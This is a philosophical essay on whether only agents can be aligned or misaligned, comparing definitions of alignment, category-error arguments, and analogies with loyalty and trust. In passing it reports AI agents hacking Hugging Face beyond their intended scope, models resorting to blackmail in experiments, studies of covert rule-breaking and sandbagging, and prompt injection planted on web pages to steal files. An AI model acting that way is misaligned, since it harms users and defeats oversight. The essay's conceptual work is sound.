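# Whether only agents can be aligned or misaligned

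## What people mean by "aligned" and "misaligned"

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do, or aim at, what people want from them. Researchers call a system aligned when it does this and misaligned when it does not. The concern predates these terms. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

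Wiener assumes in his warning that the machine has a purpose. Much software doesn't have one in any obvious sense, and some people argue that "aligned" and "misaligned", like "loyal" and "disloyal", apply only to things that pursue goals. On their view, a thermostat is neither aligned nor misaligned, and the same is probably true of a search engine and may be true of a language model.

An *alignment verdict* is any statement that a given system is aligned, misaligned, or neither. The *agency condition* is the claim that a system must be an agent to be aligned or misaligned. The questions are whether this claim is true and whether "neither" is a coherent and useful verdict for systems that are not agents.

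### Agents, goals and language models

An agent is a system that selects its behavior to pursue goals. A goal is a state of affairs that the behavior works to bring about, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. For example, someone who wants to be in New York on Friday buys a ticket, looks up the departure time and sets an alarm. The goal explains why these otherwise unrelated acts occur together.

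Accounts differ widely over what else an agent needs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, uses "agent" in the thin sense that is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by rewarding good results. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its *policy* is a rule that takes all the actions and observations so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. An agent in this sense doesn't have to want anything. The paper's formal setting even leaves out the reward function, the score that would mark one outcome as better than another. A thermostat fits the description. It observes the temperature, its two actions are heating on and heating off, and its policy is to choose between them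 by comparing the temperature with a threshold.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses a much more demanding concept, agentic planning, which he regards as not very different from plain agency. The system has a model of the world that represents the outcomes of its possible actions, and it uses the model to pick actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives. It can run any algorithm, as long as it fits this description closely enough for predictions based on the description to work. By that standard the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero are agents, while thermostats, bottlecaps, forest fires and balls rolling down hills are not. Carlsmith leaves GPT-3, a language model from 2020, undecided, because such a system might do something like planning while it composes a text, and we couldn't tell from the text alone. Writing an excellent business plan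 on request doesn't by itself make a system an agentic planner, since the system doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the word that comes next. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text, and repeating. After this training alone, it is called a *base* model. It will complete a half-written recipe, but it may follow a question with five more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it.

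A chat assistant is a base model that developers have trained further, reinforcing the kinds of answer people prefer, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. An AI agent with tools is usually the same sort of model running in a loop. Software passes the model's output to a web browser, a command line or a mailbox, feeds the result back as new text, and repeats this until the model finishes the task. The industry calls this arrangement an "AI agent" whether or not it is an agent in the thin or the thick sense.

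### Three families of definition

The definitions of alignment in circulation fall into three families: some concern a system's goals, some its behavior, and some combine the two.

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, gave a goal-based definition that many later writers use. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He intends the definition to describe the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, and he illustrates it with a human assistant. If the assistant buys apples because they think H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned because they were trying to do what H wants. Learning about the oranges would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

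Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system at all. This problem matters a good deal for thermostats and search engines. He thinks it is a mistake to infer that a system is trying to do whatever its developers optimized it for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that a human has an incentive to maximize it. By the same reasoning, the fact that developers tuned a search engine for clicks does not by itself mean that it is trying to get clicks.

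He also remarks, in parentheses, that the question may stop being meaningful for very low capabilities, for instance when the assistant can't recognize or communicate with H. That leaves some room for a system to be neither aligned nor misaligned, but the reason he gives is low capability, and a highly capable system without goals would be a different case. Three years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that a system is "misaligned if it's not trying to do what we want it to do." Taken literally, this makes a stone misaligned, because a stone isn't trying to do anything. He can hardly have meant that, since the bad case he goes on to describe is an AI working at cross purposes to humanity, but his wording leaves no room for a system to be neither.

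Other goal-based definitions apply "aligned" and "misaligned" to the goals themselves. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, equate misaligned goals with goals that are very undesirable from a human perspective. Ngo used nearly the same wording in a later chapter with Adam Bales, which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in a survey of such definitions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). If the words describe goals, they don't apply to a system without goals.

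Behavior-based definitions require only that the system behave in a certain way. Leike and colleagues define a solution to the alignment problem as "a policy producing behavior that is in accordance with the user's intentions", which doesn't require the system to have intentions of its own. Kenton and colleagues (2021) similarly describe the problem as how to create an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants", a line that Wood-Thomas (2022) quotes for students in *AI Alignment and LLMs*. Both papers use the word "agent", but in the paper by Leike and colleagues it means only something with a policy.

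They use "aligned" even more loosely outside the formal definition. They describe an agent's incentives as misaligned with the objectives its user has in mind, and they say that BLEU, a formula for scoring machine translations, is not aligned with our intentions, because it is a poor proxy for translation quality and optimizing it directly yields degenerate results. Since BLEU is not an agent, defenders of the agency condition need to explain this usage, which is ordinary among people who work on the problem. They can reply that a measure is aligned in a different sense from a system, much as a bank account is healthy in a different sense from a patient.

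Großmann warns against confusing behavior with outcomes. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may never get the chance to cause any. If people decide what they intended only after they see the damage, they can call almost any damage unintended, and "misaligned" becomes a label for whatever went wrong. Judging alignment by behavior therefore requires an intention that someone fixed beforehand.

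The mixed family contains two definitions that combine goals and behavior in quite different ways. Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned only when it is unintended and arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives"; Thorstad quotes the same definition from a chapter Carlsmith published in 2025. Suppose a stock-trading system loses money because it was wrong about a price. Its user intended a profit, so the system has fallen short on a behavior-based definition. Carlsmith classes the loss as unintended but not misaligned, since the system was trying to make money and did it badly. He compares misaligned behavior to an employee stealing from the company, and failures like the trading loss to an employee giving a poor presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous account of which failures come from objectives and which from something else, and says that, if necessary,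 one could talk about unintended behavior instead of alignment.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose definition Thorstad also collects, counts a model as aligned if it pursues goals, has values *or* optimizes an objective function of the kind its designers want, and as misaligned otherwise. An objective function is a formula that assigns a score to each possible result. A program can pick the highest-scoring result without anything most people would call a goal or a value, so the "or" means Dung's definition includes systems that Carlsmith's wording may exclude. Großmann uses a similar "or" when he summarizes current usage, in which misalignment covers failures where a system's "behavior or objectives deviate from what humans intend."

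Thorstad sorts these definitions a little differently. He classes Carlsmith's definition as behavioral and calls Dung's approach pluralistic. For simplicity, he then treats misalignment as a matter of undesirable goals, expecting most of his discussion to carry over to the other definitions. That is reasonable in a paper about power-seeking agents, which have both goals and behavior, but less safe for a thermostat, where the question is whether a system without goals can satisfy the definition at all. Carlsmith's definition should be separated from Leike's on this question, because it counts bad behavior as misaligned only if the behavior comes from the system's objectives.

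Writers also disagree about whose wishes count. Christiano refers to an operator, Leike and colleagues to a user, Carlsmith and Dung to designers, and Ngo and his coauthors to humans generally. A search engine that fills its first page with advertisements might suit its designers and annoy its users, so two people could disagree about whether it is aligned without disagreeing about agency. Below, we assume that designers and users want the same thing unless otherwise stated.

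### Seven test cases

People arguing about whether only agents can be aligned tend to switch between examples, so it helps to use a fixed set. The examples here are ordered roughly from least to most agent-like.

- A stone lies where someone left it. It takes in no information and selects nothing, so any definition that gives it a verdict needs a good excuse.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room drops below a set temperature and off again when the room is warm enough.
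- A search engine takes a query and returns a list of pages, in an order that reflects some estimate of how well each one answers it.
- A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to put in front of a person next, typically by predicting what that person will watch or click, and it updates its predictions from the response.
- A base language model continues whatever text it receives.
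- A chat assistant answers questions and carries out requests in conversation.
- A long-running AI agent takes on a task that may last hours or days, and works through it with tools, checking results and changing course as it goes.

The three families of definitions already differ on the second and third cases. One example is a working thermostat. Another is a search engine that ranks pages by predicted clicks as a stand-in for usefulness. Everyone involved wants useful answers, but the engine regularly places a lurid page above a helpful one. Apart from Carlsmith's remark that thermostats don't plan, none of the writers above ruled on these cases. The entries below apply their wording.

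| Definition | Working thermostat | Search engine that ranks by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based: it tries to do what its operator wants | Neither, unless switching the heating counts as trying | Neither, unless ranking counts as trying |
| Behavior-based: it behaves as its user intends | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Mixed (Carlsmith): unintended behavior due to its objectives | Not misaligned | Misaligned only if getting clicks is an objective of the engine itself |
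| Mixed (Dung): its goals, values or objective function match its designers' wishes | Aligned, if holding a temperature counts as a goal | Misaligned, since it optimizes the wrong function |

The "neither" in the goal-based row depends on how strictly people talk about goals. People readily describe a microwave as trying to warm their food or a thermostat as trying to keep the house at a certain temperature. Carlsmith prefers the word "planning" partly because speakers are less tempted to use it this loosely. Anyone who takes these descriptions literally will call the thermostat aligned, which matches the behavior-based row.

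Carlsmith calls a system *fully aligned* if it would not engage in misaligned behavior in response to any physically possible input. He counts behavior as misaligned only if it stems from a problem with the system's objectives. If a thermostat has no objectives, none of its behavior can be misaligned in this sense, so it is fully aligned, and so is a stone. Carlsmith wrote the definition with sophisticated planners in mind and presumably wouldn't defend it for stones. Still, a definition that mentions objectives can classify things that have none as aligned.

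The definitions mostly agree on the case at the other end of the list. Großmann cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but went ahead, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The evaluation group METR called this a misalignment incident. The behavior was unintended, and the agent's words are at least some evidence that the cause was what it was pursuing rather than a misunderstanding, so all three families of definitions count it as misalignment.

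The choice of definition therefore matters most for systems whose agency is in doubt. Someone who adopts Christiano's definition has nearly accepted the agency condition, and someone who adopts Leike's in its thin sense has nearly rejected it. Defenders of the condition have to show that people who call a search engine misaligned because of how it behaves are misusing the word, and citing Christiano's definition isn't enough to show that.

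## The argument that alignment talk about non-agents is a category error

The usual way to show that people misuse the word is to accuse them of a category error, which means applying a word to the wrong kind of thing. Suppose the owner of a search engine that ranks pages by clicks calls it misaligned. A defender of the agency condition doesn't reply that the engine is in fact aligned. The reply is that the owner has made the sort of mistake people make when they ask what color a number is. Step by step, the argument runs:

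1. To call a system aligned or misaligned is to say how its goals compare with someone's goals or values.
2. Only agents have goals.
3. This system is not an agent.
4. So it is neither aligned nor misaligned.

If the three premises are true, the system has no goals, so there is nothing to compare with anyone's wishes. Only premise 1 is about what "aligned" means, so the charge of misusing the word depends mainly on it.

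### Ryle's category mistakes

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the term "category mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle* repeats the example of someone who supposes that a university is an entity in the same sense as its colleges, libraries and laboratories. Another such mistake is to suppose that team spirit is real in the way that batters and fielders are.

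Ryle held that a sentence containing a category mistake is absurd, which is different from being false. Its words and grammar are ordinary, but one expression is of the wrong type to combine with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* adapts an example from his book. It would be absurd to infer from "She came home in a Chevrolet and a flood of tears" that she came home in two things. The encyclopedia's *Category Mistakes* uses "The number two is blue" as its standard example. Philosophers have mostly debated why such sentences sound wrong without agreeing on a definition of a category mistake, and they identify new cases by their resemblance to familiar ones.

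"The search engine is misaligned" doesn't sound wrong in that way, at least to people who work on search engines. This is awkward for the argument but doesn't refute it, because Ryle thought that some category mistakes are hard to spot. The one he cared about most, "There is a mind and a body", sounds sensible. He thought that to expose such a mistake, one has to draw out the contradictions or absurdities that follow from it. Anyone who says that a search engine can't be misaligned therefore has to show what goes wrong when people talk as if it could.

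### Costa's argument from the vocabulary

*The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) is an extended attempt to show this for language models. Mariana Lins Costa, a philosopher at the State University of Ceará in Brazil, relies on Nietzsche's critique of language rather than Ryle's. She examines "agentic misalignment", the AI company Anthropic's label for the results of an experiment in which language models resorted to blackmail.

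She examines the two words separately. For "misalignment" she quotes a 2025 paper by Naik and colleagues, who define it as a conflict between "the internal goals pursued by the model" and the goals its deployer intended. Researchers who start from this definition have already assumed that models have internal goals. "Agentic" refers to running a model in a loop with tools. Costa supposes that engineers named this setup after agents because it does things that only people did before. In her view, the vocabulary already implied agency before anyone ran an experiment, and the experimenters then "discovered" it in their results.

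Costa also finds that researchers are inconsistent about intention. Naik and colleagues describe the model's goals as unintended and spontaneous, yet they call the phenomenon "intent misalignment". A 2025 report by Apollo Research and OpenAI describes "covert actions" in its abstract as secret rule-breaking or intentional underperformance, but in the body it defines them independently of the system's intent, which can be hard to establish. Costa regards this as a pattern in the field, not careless editing. Her criticism of the wording is fair, but Apollo and OpenAI still had something to measure after removing intent from their definition, which suggests that talk of goals was less essential to their work than she implies.

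Costa proposes describing the same results in terms of next-word probabilities, without an agent. Researchers would ask how probable a harmful continuation is, given a particular story, rather than how often a model *chooses* a harmful act. When a story is full of betrayal and leaves few ways out, another betrayal is a coherent way to continue it, and nothing in this description corresponds to someone who wants that outcome.

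The proposal draws on Nietzsche's claim that grammar misleads us into supplying a doer for every deed. We say that lightning flashes, as though the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. Costa thinks "the model wants X" repeats this error. But Nietzsche's claim also applies to people, as Costa accepts, and the category-error argument needs to separate agents from everything else. If there are no doers anywhere, an employee who embezzles isn't misaligned either, and whatever lets us still criticize the employee might let us criticize the software too. Her narrower claim that nothing inside a language model corresponds to an agent supports the argument better. It doesn't depend on Nietzsche, though it would need evidence about models.

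Costa also defines misalignment in her own words as a discrepancy between the ethical parameters a system's developers set and the outputs and "internal reasoning" the system produces. This definition doesn't require goals, since a system without them can still produce text that violates its developers' rules. So even if Costa is right that models have no goals, she has undermined only the definitions that mention goals.

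### Others who make the charge

Several other writers accuse alignment researchers of a similar confusion, but they disagree about what the systems lack. Diogo Araújo, in the preprint *On the Psychology of a Large Language Model*, calls using words like "deception" and "intent" for language models a "fundamental category error". He holds that an agent must have feelings, rational autonomy and subjective experience over time, and that language models have none of these. Armando Vieira, who lectures on applied AI at the University of Tartu, argues that most alignment proposals "target the wrong ontological category" because they try to give morality to systems that experience nothing.

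These are much stronger requirements than having goals. Araújo and Vieira's argument is about whether a machine can be a moral agent, so it supports step 4 only if being aligned requires being moral, which is hard to believe. A company can ask whether its trading program pursues profit, as it was built to, without first asking whether the program feels anything.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, also call it a "conceptual error" to interpret deception and blackmail by language models as alignment failure or malign agency, as is commonly done. They argue that the models have absorbed the statistical record of human dealings, including coercive ones, and reproduce its patterns in situations of extreme inequality of power or information. Like Costa's explanation, this accounts for the origin of the behavior but doesn't show that the models lack goals,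 since people can learn a habit of coercion from their surroundings and still have goals.

Edervaldo Melo makes a more modest complaint. He distinguishes instruments, systems and agents, and argues that talk of a system's values or intentions sometimes shifts responsibility away from the people who design and deploy it. That is a good reason to be careful with the vocabulary, but it also applies to systems that do have goals, since their designers are still responsible for them.

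*Against Coercion* (2026) shares this demanding idea of alignment but reaches the opposite verdict. It asks the reader to imagine waking up as an intelligent machine whose designers say it must align with their values or be destroyed. The author would respond with mistrust, not alignment "in the sense of wholehearted identification". Only something with an outlook of its own can identify wholeheartedly with a value, so this idea of alignment is close to premise 1. But the author takes digital agency seriously and would reject premise 3 for some machines.

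The LessWrong post *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* uses the term "category mistake" for an unrelated objection. It objects to treating alignment as a technical problem that a team could solve once and for all, which is compatible with any view about agency.

### Wheels, margins and software

Premise 1 is false for the ordinary meaning of "misaligned". A mechanic calls a car's wheels misaligned when their angles differ from the manufacturer's specification, and a typesetter calls a line of text misaligned when it starts to one side of the margin. Wheels and text have no goals, but they are misaligned because they depart from a standard.

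Defenders can legitimately reply that they meant only the sense that applies to AI. Ice can be treacherous without betraying anyone, but nobody infers that a treacherous friend needn't be an agent. Ryle would have expected this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished mere puns, such as "bank", from the much larger class of words whose meaning shifts with context while their uses stay connected. "Misaligned" seems to belong to the larger class, since wheels, text and AI systems can all depart from a standard that someone set. That connection doesn't settle whether the AI sense also requires a goal.

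The sentence about the Chevrolet suggests a rough test. "Her front wheels and her AI agent are both misaligned" sounds like a joke, as it should if "misaligned" has two senses. The wheels example is therefore little help to critics of premise 1. But "Her search engine and her AI agent are both misaligned" doesn't sound like a joke, so the search engine seems to be misaligned in the same sense as the agent. This is weak evidence, because people learn how to use a technical word partly from its definitions.

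Many of those definitions, including the one by Leike and colleagues, don't require the system to have goals. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) describes alignment as the fidelity of "an entity's behavior to an intended goal", and that goal belongs to whoever intended it. (The same passage also discusses keeping a system's "learned objectives" in line with human intent, which is a different idea.) *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes alignment as how well software performs given its programmer's specification, a standard that a tax calculator can meet or fail.

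*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) comes closer to premise 1. It counts an AI as misaligned whenever it chooses behavior using a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. But it also calls fairness and bias in machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally alignment problems", and a program that scores loan applications can be biased without obviously pursuing anything. Thorstad finds that the definitions he surveys share only a reference to "goals or behaviors" that people did not intend or would not want, whereas premise 1 covers only goals.

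### Misalignment in a single tool call

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the clearest example of a goal-free definition. It defines misalignment "at the level of tool invocation", meaning each separate use of a tool by an AI agent. If a user asks an agent to request \$30 from Daniel, and the agent instead calls the tool for sending money and pays him \$30, that call is misaligned.

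They distinguish three ways for a call to go wrong. The agent may pick the wrong tool, as it did with Daniel. It may pick the right tool but fill in details, such as an amount or a recipient, that neither the request nor the earlier steps support. Or it may act on one reading of a vague request when it should have asked. A user who tells the agent to "handle" some payment requests might want it to pay them, reject them or just report them, so an agent that pays without asking has made an unjustified guess.

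She and colleagues built a program that checks each proposed call before it runs. The program uses the tool, its inputs, the user's request, the tool's documentation and the record of earlier calls to classify the call as aligned or misaligned. To approve the choice of tool, for example, it must find that the tool's documented function would serve some subtask that advances the request. It needs no information about the agent's goals. On one benchmark, it misclassified 2.1 percent of misaligned runs, compared with 44.3 percent when a language model classified the calls directly. On another, the rate fell less, from 32.4 to 18.7 percent. Researchers can therefore apply this notion of misalignment and measure how well they do, whatever its faults.

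Others call a single piece of text misaligned. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a paper on training models with rewards for misbehavior, instructs its grader to assess one response at a time. A response to a hypothetical scenario still counts as misaligned if it expresses misaligned wishes, and the grader doesn't have to decide whether the model really has them.

### Whether these uses change the subject

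Defenders of premise 1 can say that people who use the word this way are no longer discussing what made misalignment worth naming. The agent that paid Daniel misunderstood its instructions. Christiano's assistant with the apples made the same kind of mistake, and Christiano counts that assistant as aligned, whereas She and colleagues would count the payment as misaligned. She and colleagues acknowledge the other use when they set aside malicious behavior by agents, which people also call misalignment, as an equally important but distinct concern.

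The case for a separate word is that mistakes and wrong aims change differently as systems improve. A better model will misread fewer requests, so mistakes like the payment to Daniel should become rarer. But if an agent's aim were to enrich Daniel, a better model would do it more reliably and might conceal it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) draws the related conclusion that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objectives may behave well when this serves them. A behavior-based definition can classify such a system as misaligned only by counting what it would do in untested situations.

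The distinction also matters in arguments about catastrophe. Thorstad observes that to infer the disempowerment of humanity from misalignment, one needs a much stronger notion of misalignment than the common definitions provide. One candidate he gives is that agents consider human disempowerment far less bad than they should. A wrong tool call is no evidence of that. Someone who shows that an agent is misaligned in the sense used by She and colleagues, and then infers that it might seize power, is using "misaligned" in two different senses.

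A related worry is that "misaligned" comes to mean no more than "bad". Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, note that AI safety researchers often call toxic speech, invented facts and unauthorized actions by agents all "misalignment". Großmann's warning about outcomes applies here, since people cannot test independently for misalignment if it is a catch-all explanation for failure. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might well have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later did severe harm, anyone judging by consequences would have to call the system misaligned, and it is unclear how many years they should wait before deciding.

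He proposes fixing the target in advance, much as courts in negligence cases judge an action by what people could have known at the time. This restricts the use of the word without requiring the system to have goals. The objection doesn't defeat the definition by She and colleagues, because the user's request to Daniel existed before the agent paid him. It counts against judging alignment by outcomes, but defenders of the agency condition can't use it to rule out judging alignment by behavior.

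The point about misdirected competence is better, but it doesn't clearly favor agents either. The search engine discussed earlier ranks pages by clicks, though everyone wants useful pages. If its developers improve its predictions, it will get better at finding lurid pages that people click on and may become less useful. This differs from misreading a request, because a more accurate engine can be worse for its users. So misdirected competence, which was supposed to justify a separate word, also appears in a system that few people would call an agent.

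A defender could say that the engine does have a goal, which is to get clicks. Premise 1 can then stand, but either the engine is an agent or premise 2 is false. Alternatively, the defender could deny that the engine has a goal and find another reason to reserve "misaligned" for systems that have one. A plausible reason is that systems with goals might hide how they will behave, whereas a search engine doesn't behave well in testing so that it can rank lurid pages later. That would justify a special word for systems that might deceive their testers, but it would not show that calling the search engine misaligned is nonsense, which the charge of a category error requires. Premise 1 is therefore more convincing as a proposal about how to use "misaligned" than as an account of what the word already means.

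### What the other two premises need

Even if we accept the proposal, the argument works only if "goal" has the same meaning in premises 1 and 2. If a goal is any state of affairs that a system's behavior is directed toward, a thermostat has one, and "only agents have goals" is true only if thermostats are agents. If a goal must be something the system represents and plans for, premise 2 is much more plausible. But premise 1 then has to mean that alignment concerns represented goals, which excludes the thermostat, and probably the search engine, by definition.

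*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate possibility, the "agentic tool". Such a system can pursue specified goals and act with some independence, while the people who design and use it still set its objectives and limits. It needn't have humanlike intentions or bear moral responsibility. Anyone who reserves "agent" for things with humanlike intentions must either deny that these tools have goals or give up premise 2.

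Premise 3 asserts that a particular system is not an agent, which needs no defense for a stone. For language models, Freire and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or of the forms of agency that people sometimes attribute to them. They warn that experts who use intentional language can beg the question, and that even an active verb, as in "ChatGPT says", may seem to presuppose an agent. But a lack of strong evidence for agency doesn't establish that a system is not an agent. Explaining the system's mechanism doesn't establish this either, since a person's behavior can also be described in terms of cells and electrical signals, and the person still has goals.

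A defender of premise 3 therefore needs a criterion that some purposeful-looking systems fail. Figà-Talamanca offers one in *From AI to Octopi and Back*. He starts from three conditions that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders set for an artificial agent: it must interact with its surroundings, act with some autonomy and adapt. He argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three but are not agents, because we can understand what a tentacle does only by reference to the whole octopus.

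A search engine might be like a tentacle, with the company that runs it as the octopus. It would then be the company that pursues clicks and is misaligned with the search engine's users. To extend this to long-running AI agents, a defender of the argument would have to show that their behavior, too, can only be explained by reference to the people who deploy them. That would be difficult for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not intended the attack.

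## Loyalty, betrayal and trust as models for alignment

Much of the category-error argument's appeal comes from a comparison with loyalty. We don't call a thermostat loyal for keeping the house warm or disloyal for letting it get cold. "Loyal" is an *agent-only predicate*, a word that properly applies only to agents. If "aligned" is one too, then calling a search engine misaligned is as odd as calling it a traitor, and defenders of premise 1 have an answer to the definitions that don't mention goals. To judge the comparison, we need to know why a thermostat can't be loyal or disloyal.

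### What loyalty requires

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Loyalty*, John Kleinig defines loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even though persisting may be to one's disadvantage. A loyal person is committed to protecting, or at least not endangering, the interests of whoever they are attached to. Strong feelings often accompany loyalty but aren't essential, since a lawyer can be loyal to a client without any affection. Kleinig thinks the test is conduct, above all whether the person stays when leaving would benefit them.

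A thermostat persists, in a way, by controlling the heating year after year, and this serves the owner's interests. But it doesn't value its connection with the owner, and it gives up nothing by carrying on, since there is nothing else it would rather do. The same requirements exclude many agents. An employee who works hard purely for the salary may serve the company well for decades without being loyal to it.

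A person who lacks loyalty isn't necessarily disloyal. Kleinig associates disloyalty with the self-serving or hypocritical abandonment of a loyalty, so the loyalty must exist first. A stranger who ignores a request for help is an agent, but is neither loyal nor disloyal to the person asking. When neither term applies, the reason is often that there is no relationship, rather than no agency. Christiano's definition of misalignment doesn't require an earlier bond, since he called an AI misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want.

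### Refusing to follow a competitor

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1993 that loyalty always involves three parties. A is loyal to B only if A would refuse to abandon B's interests for those of a rival, C. Kleinig quotes him as writing that "if [a] competitor appears and beckons, the loyal will refuse to follow". The competitor doesn't have to exist, because loyalty depends on what A would do if one appeared.

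Kleinig thinks resisting a rival is only one test of loyalty. A friend who gets up at two in the morning to fetch someone whose car has broken down is showing loyalty, even though the temptation is to stay in bed, not to side with a rival. Defenders of Fletcher's view can say that the friend is showing love instead, but Kleinig replies that love and loyalty often occur together, so calling it love doesn't show that it isn't loyalty.

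Fletcher's test is attractive for AI because people can apply it by watching what a system does. But most of the test cases could pass it without any attachment. If refusing just means not following, the stone passes, but it follows no one and so isn't loyal to anyone in particular. A thermostat under a locked cover is a better candidate for loyalty because it responds only to the person with the key, and not to a lodger who wants the room at 25 degrees.

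Many website owners try to steer search engines away from users' interests by stuffing their pages with popular search terms to climb the rankings. An engine that detects this and lowers those pages' rankings resists their influence. A recommender system could similarly resist people who use fake accounts to promote their posts. A base language model is an exception, because whoever writes its input text can steer it anywhere. But developers can train a chat assistant to keep following its instructions when a user asks it to drop them.

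The long-running agent fits Fletcher's description almost literally. It reads web pages, and a stranger may have planted instructions on one of them to send the user's files to some address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that reads the instructions and carries on with its task has refused a competitor who beckoned. Its developers might have trained the model to do this, or added a filter that deletes suspicious text before the model receives it. With the filter, the system as a whole stays with its user, but it would be strange to say that any part of it is attached to the user.

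One could object that refusing involves temptation, so a thermostat that never registers the lodger's wishes hasn't refused them. The standard examples, a spouse who rebuffs a seducer and an employee who turns down a better offer, do involve temptation. But if only something that can be tempted can refuse, the test assumes an agent from the start, and so can't help show that "loyal" and "aligned" are restricted to agents for the same reason.

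### The dog and the steak

Another of Fletcher's examples, in which a burglar distracts a guard dog with a steak, is worse for the comparison. As Kleinig reports it, Fletcher's view is that the dog does not betray its owner, because "its training has simply been inadequate." Kleinig accepts that calling dogs loyal may be a convenient way to describe their behavior, but he regards this as a limited kind of loyalty, partly because the dog can't betray it and partly because we would call it blind in a human.

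The dog is an agent by almost any standard in this dispute, because it wants the steak and acts to get it. Having goals is therefore not enough to make something capable of betrayal. The dog seems to lack answerability, since we blame whoever trained it.

An AI agent that pursues the wrong goal without any idea that someone is counting on it is a textbook example of misalignment, and a researcher would say roughly that "its training was inadequate." But neither that agent nor the dog is treacherous, so neither could be misaligned if "misaligned" applied only where "treacherous" does. Defenders of the agency condition need a word that covers the dog but not the thermostat, and "betrayal" covers neither.

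The weaker sense of "loyal" fits the dog. Kleinig observes that we can also attribute loyalty to organizations, and employees often complain that their company has shown them none. A company whose search engine favors advertisers could be disloyal to its users in this sense, whether or not the engine itself can be disloyal.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers have had a similar argument about trust. Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay shaped the modern debate, distinguished trusting people, which means relying on their goodwill, from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbors supposedly used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed their trust, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. Richard Holton distinguished trust from reliance by our reactions, since we feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down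 but disappointed when something we merely rely on fails.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. It criticizes guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which called for trustworthy AI and meant the technology itself as well as its makers. On Ryan's analysis, if A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B doesn't. A also takes B to have a suitable motive, such as goodwill toward A or a commitment to doing what B ought to do, and may feel betrayed if B fails.

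A self-driving car can satisfy the conditions about confidence, competence and vulnerability. A passenger may have excellent evidence that the car drives well, and is vulnerable to its mistakes. But the car isn't moved by the thought that the passenger is counting on it, and it isn't an appropriate target of blame. Ryan therefore groups AI with a computer that won't start, an elevator that is out of order and a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work, all of which can disappoint us but can't betray us. He concludes that we can rely on AI but can't trust it.

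Ryan borrows a case from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him but don't trust him, so he could disappoint them without betraying them. He is a person with goals, so again this isn't because he lacks agency. Ryan borrows another case from Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that won't run a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to a hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no alternative. Ryan takes the case to show that only full moral agents can betray anyone.

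He restricts his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems designed for specific or limited tasks, because he considered anything more general speculative in 2020. Today's chat assistants and long-running agents do a much wider range of work than the systems he discusses. His claim that machines feel nothing may still be true of these newer systems, but it needs a separate defense.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning of Ryan and others, which closely matches the category-error argument. On this argument, trustworthiness requires the right motives, goodwill or respect for moral obligations, and AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. They stress that, on this view, AI systems are not untrustworthy either, as a malicious person would be, because applying either word to them is a category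 mistake. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had worked on the European guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" for this sort of reason.

Some philosophers reply that we can trust something that has no motives. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define a physician's trust in a medical AI system as willingness to rely on it without seeking more information about its capabilities. The physician checks the system's performance for a while and starts to trust it when they stop checking. Ryan would call this reliance rather than trust. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that either side can win the argument, because philosophers who disagree about what trust is also disagree about which relationships are examples of it, and so have no agreed cases to test their accounts against.

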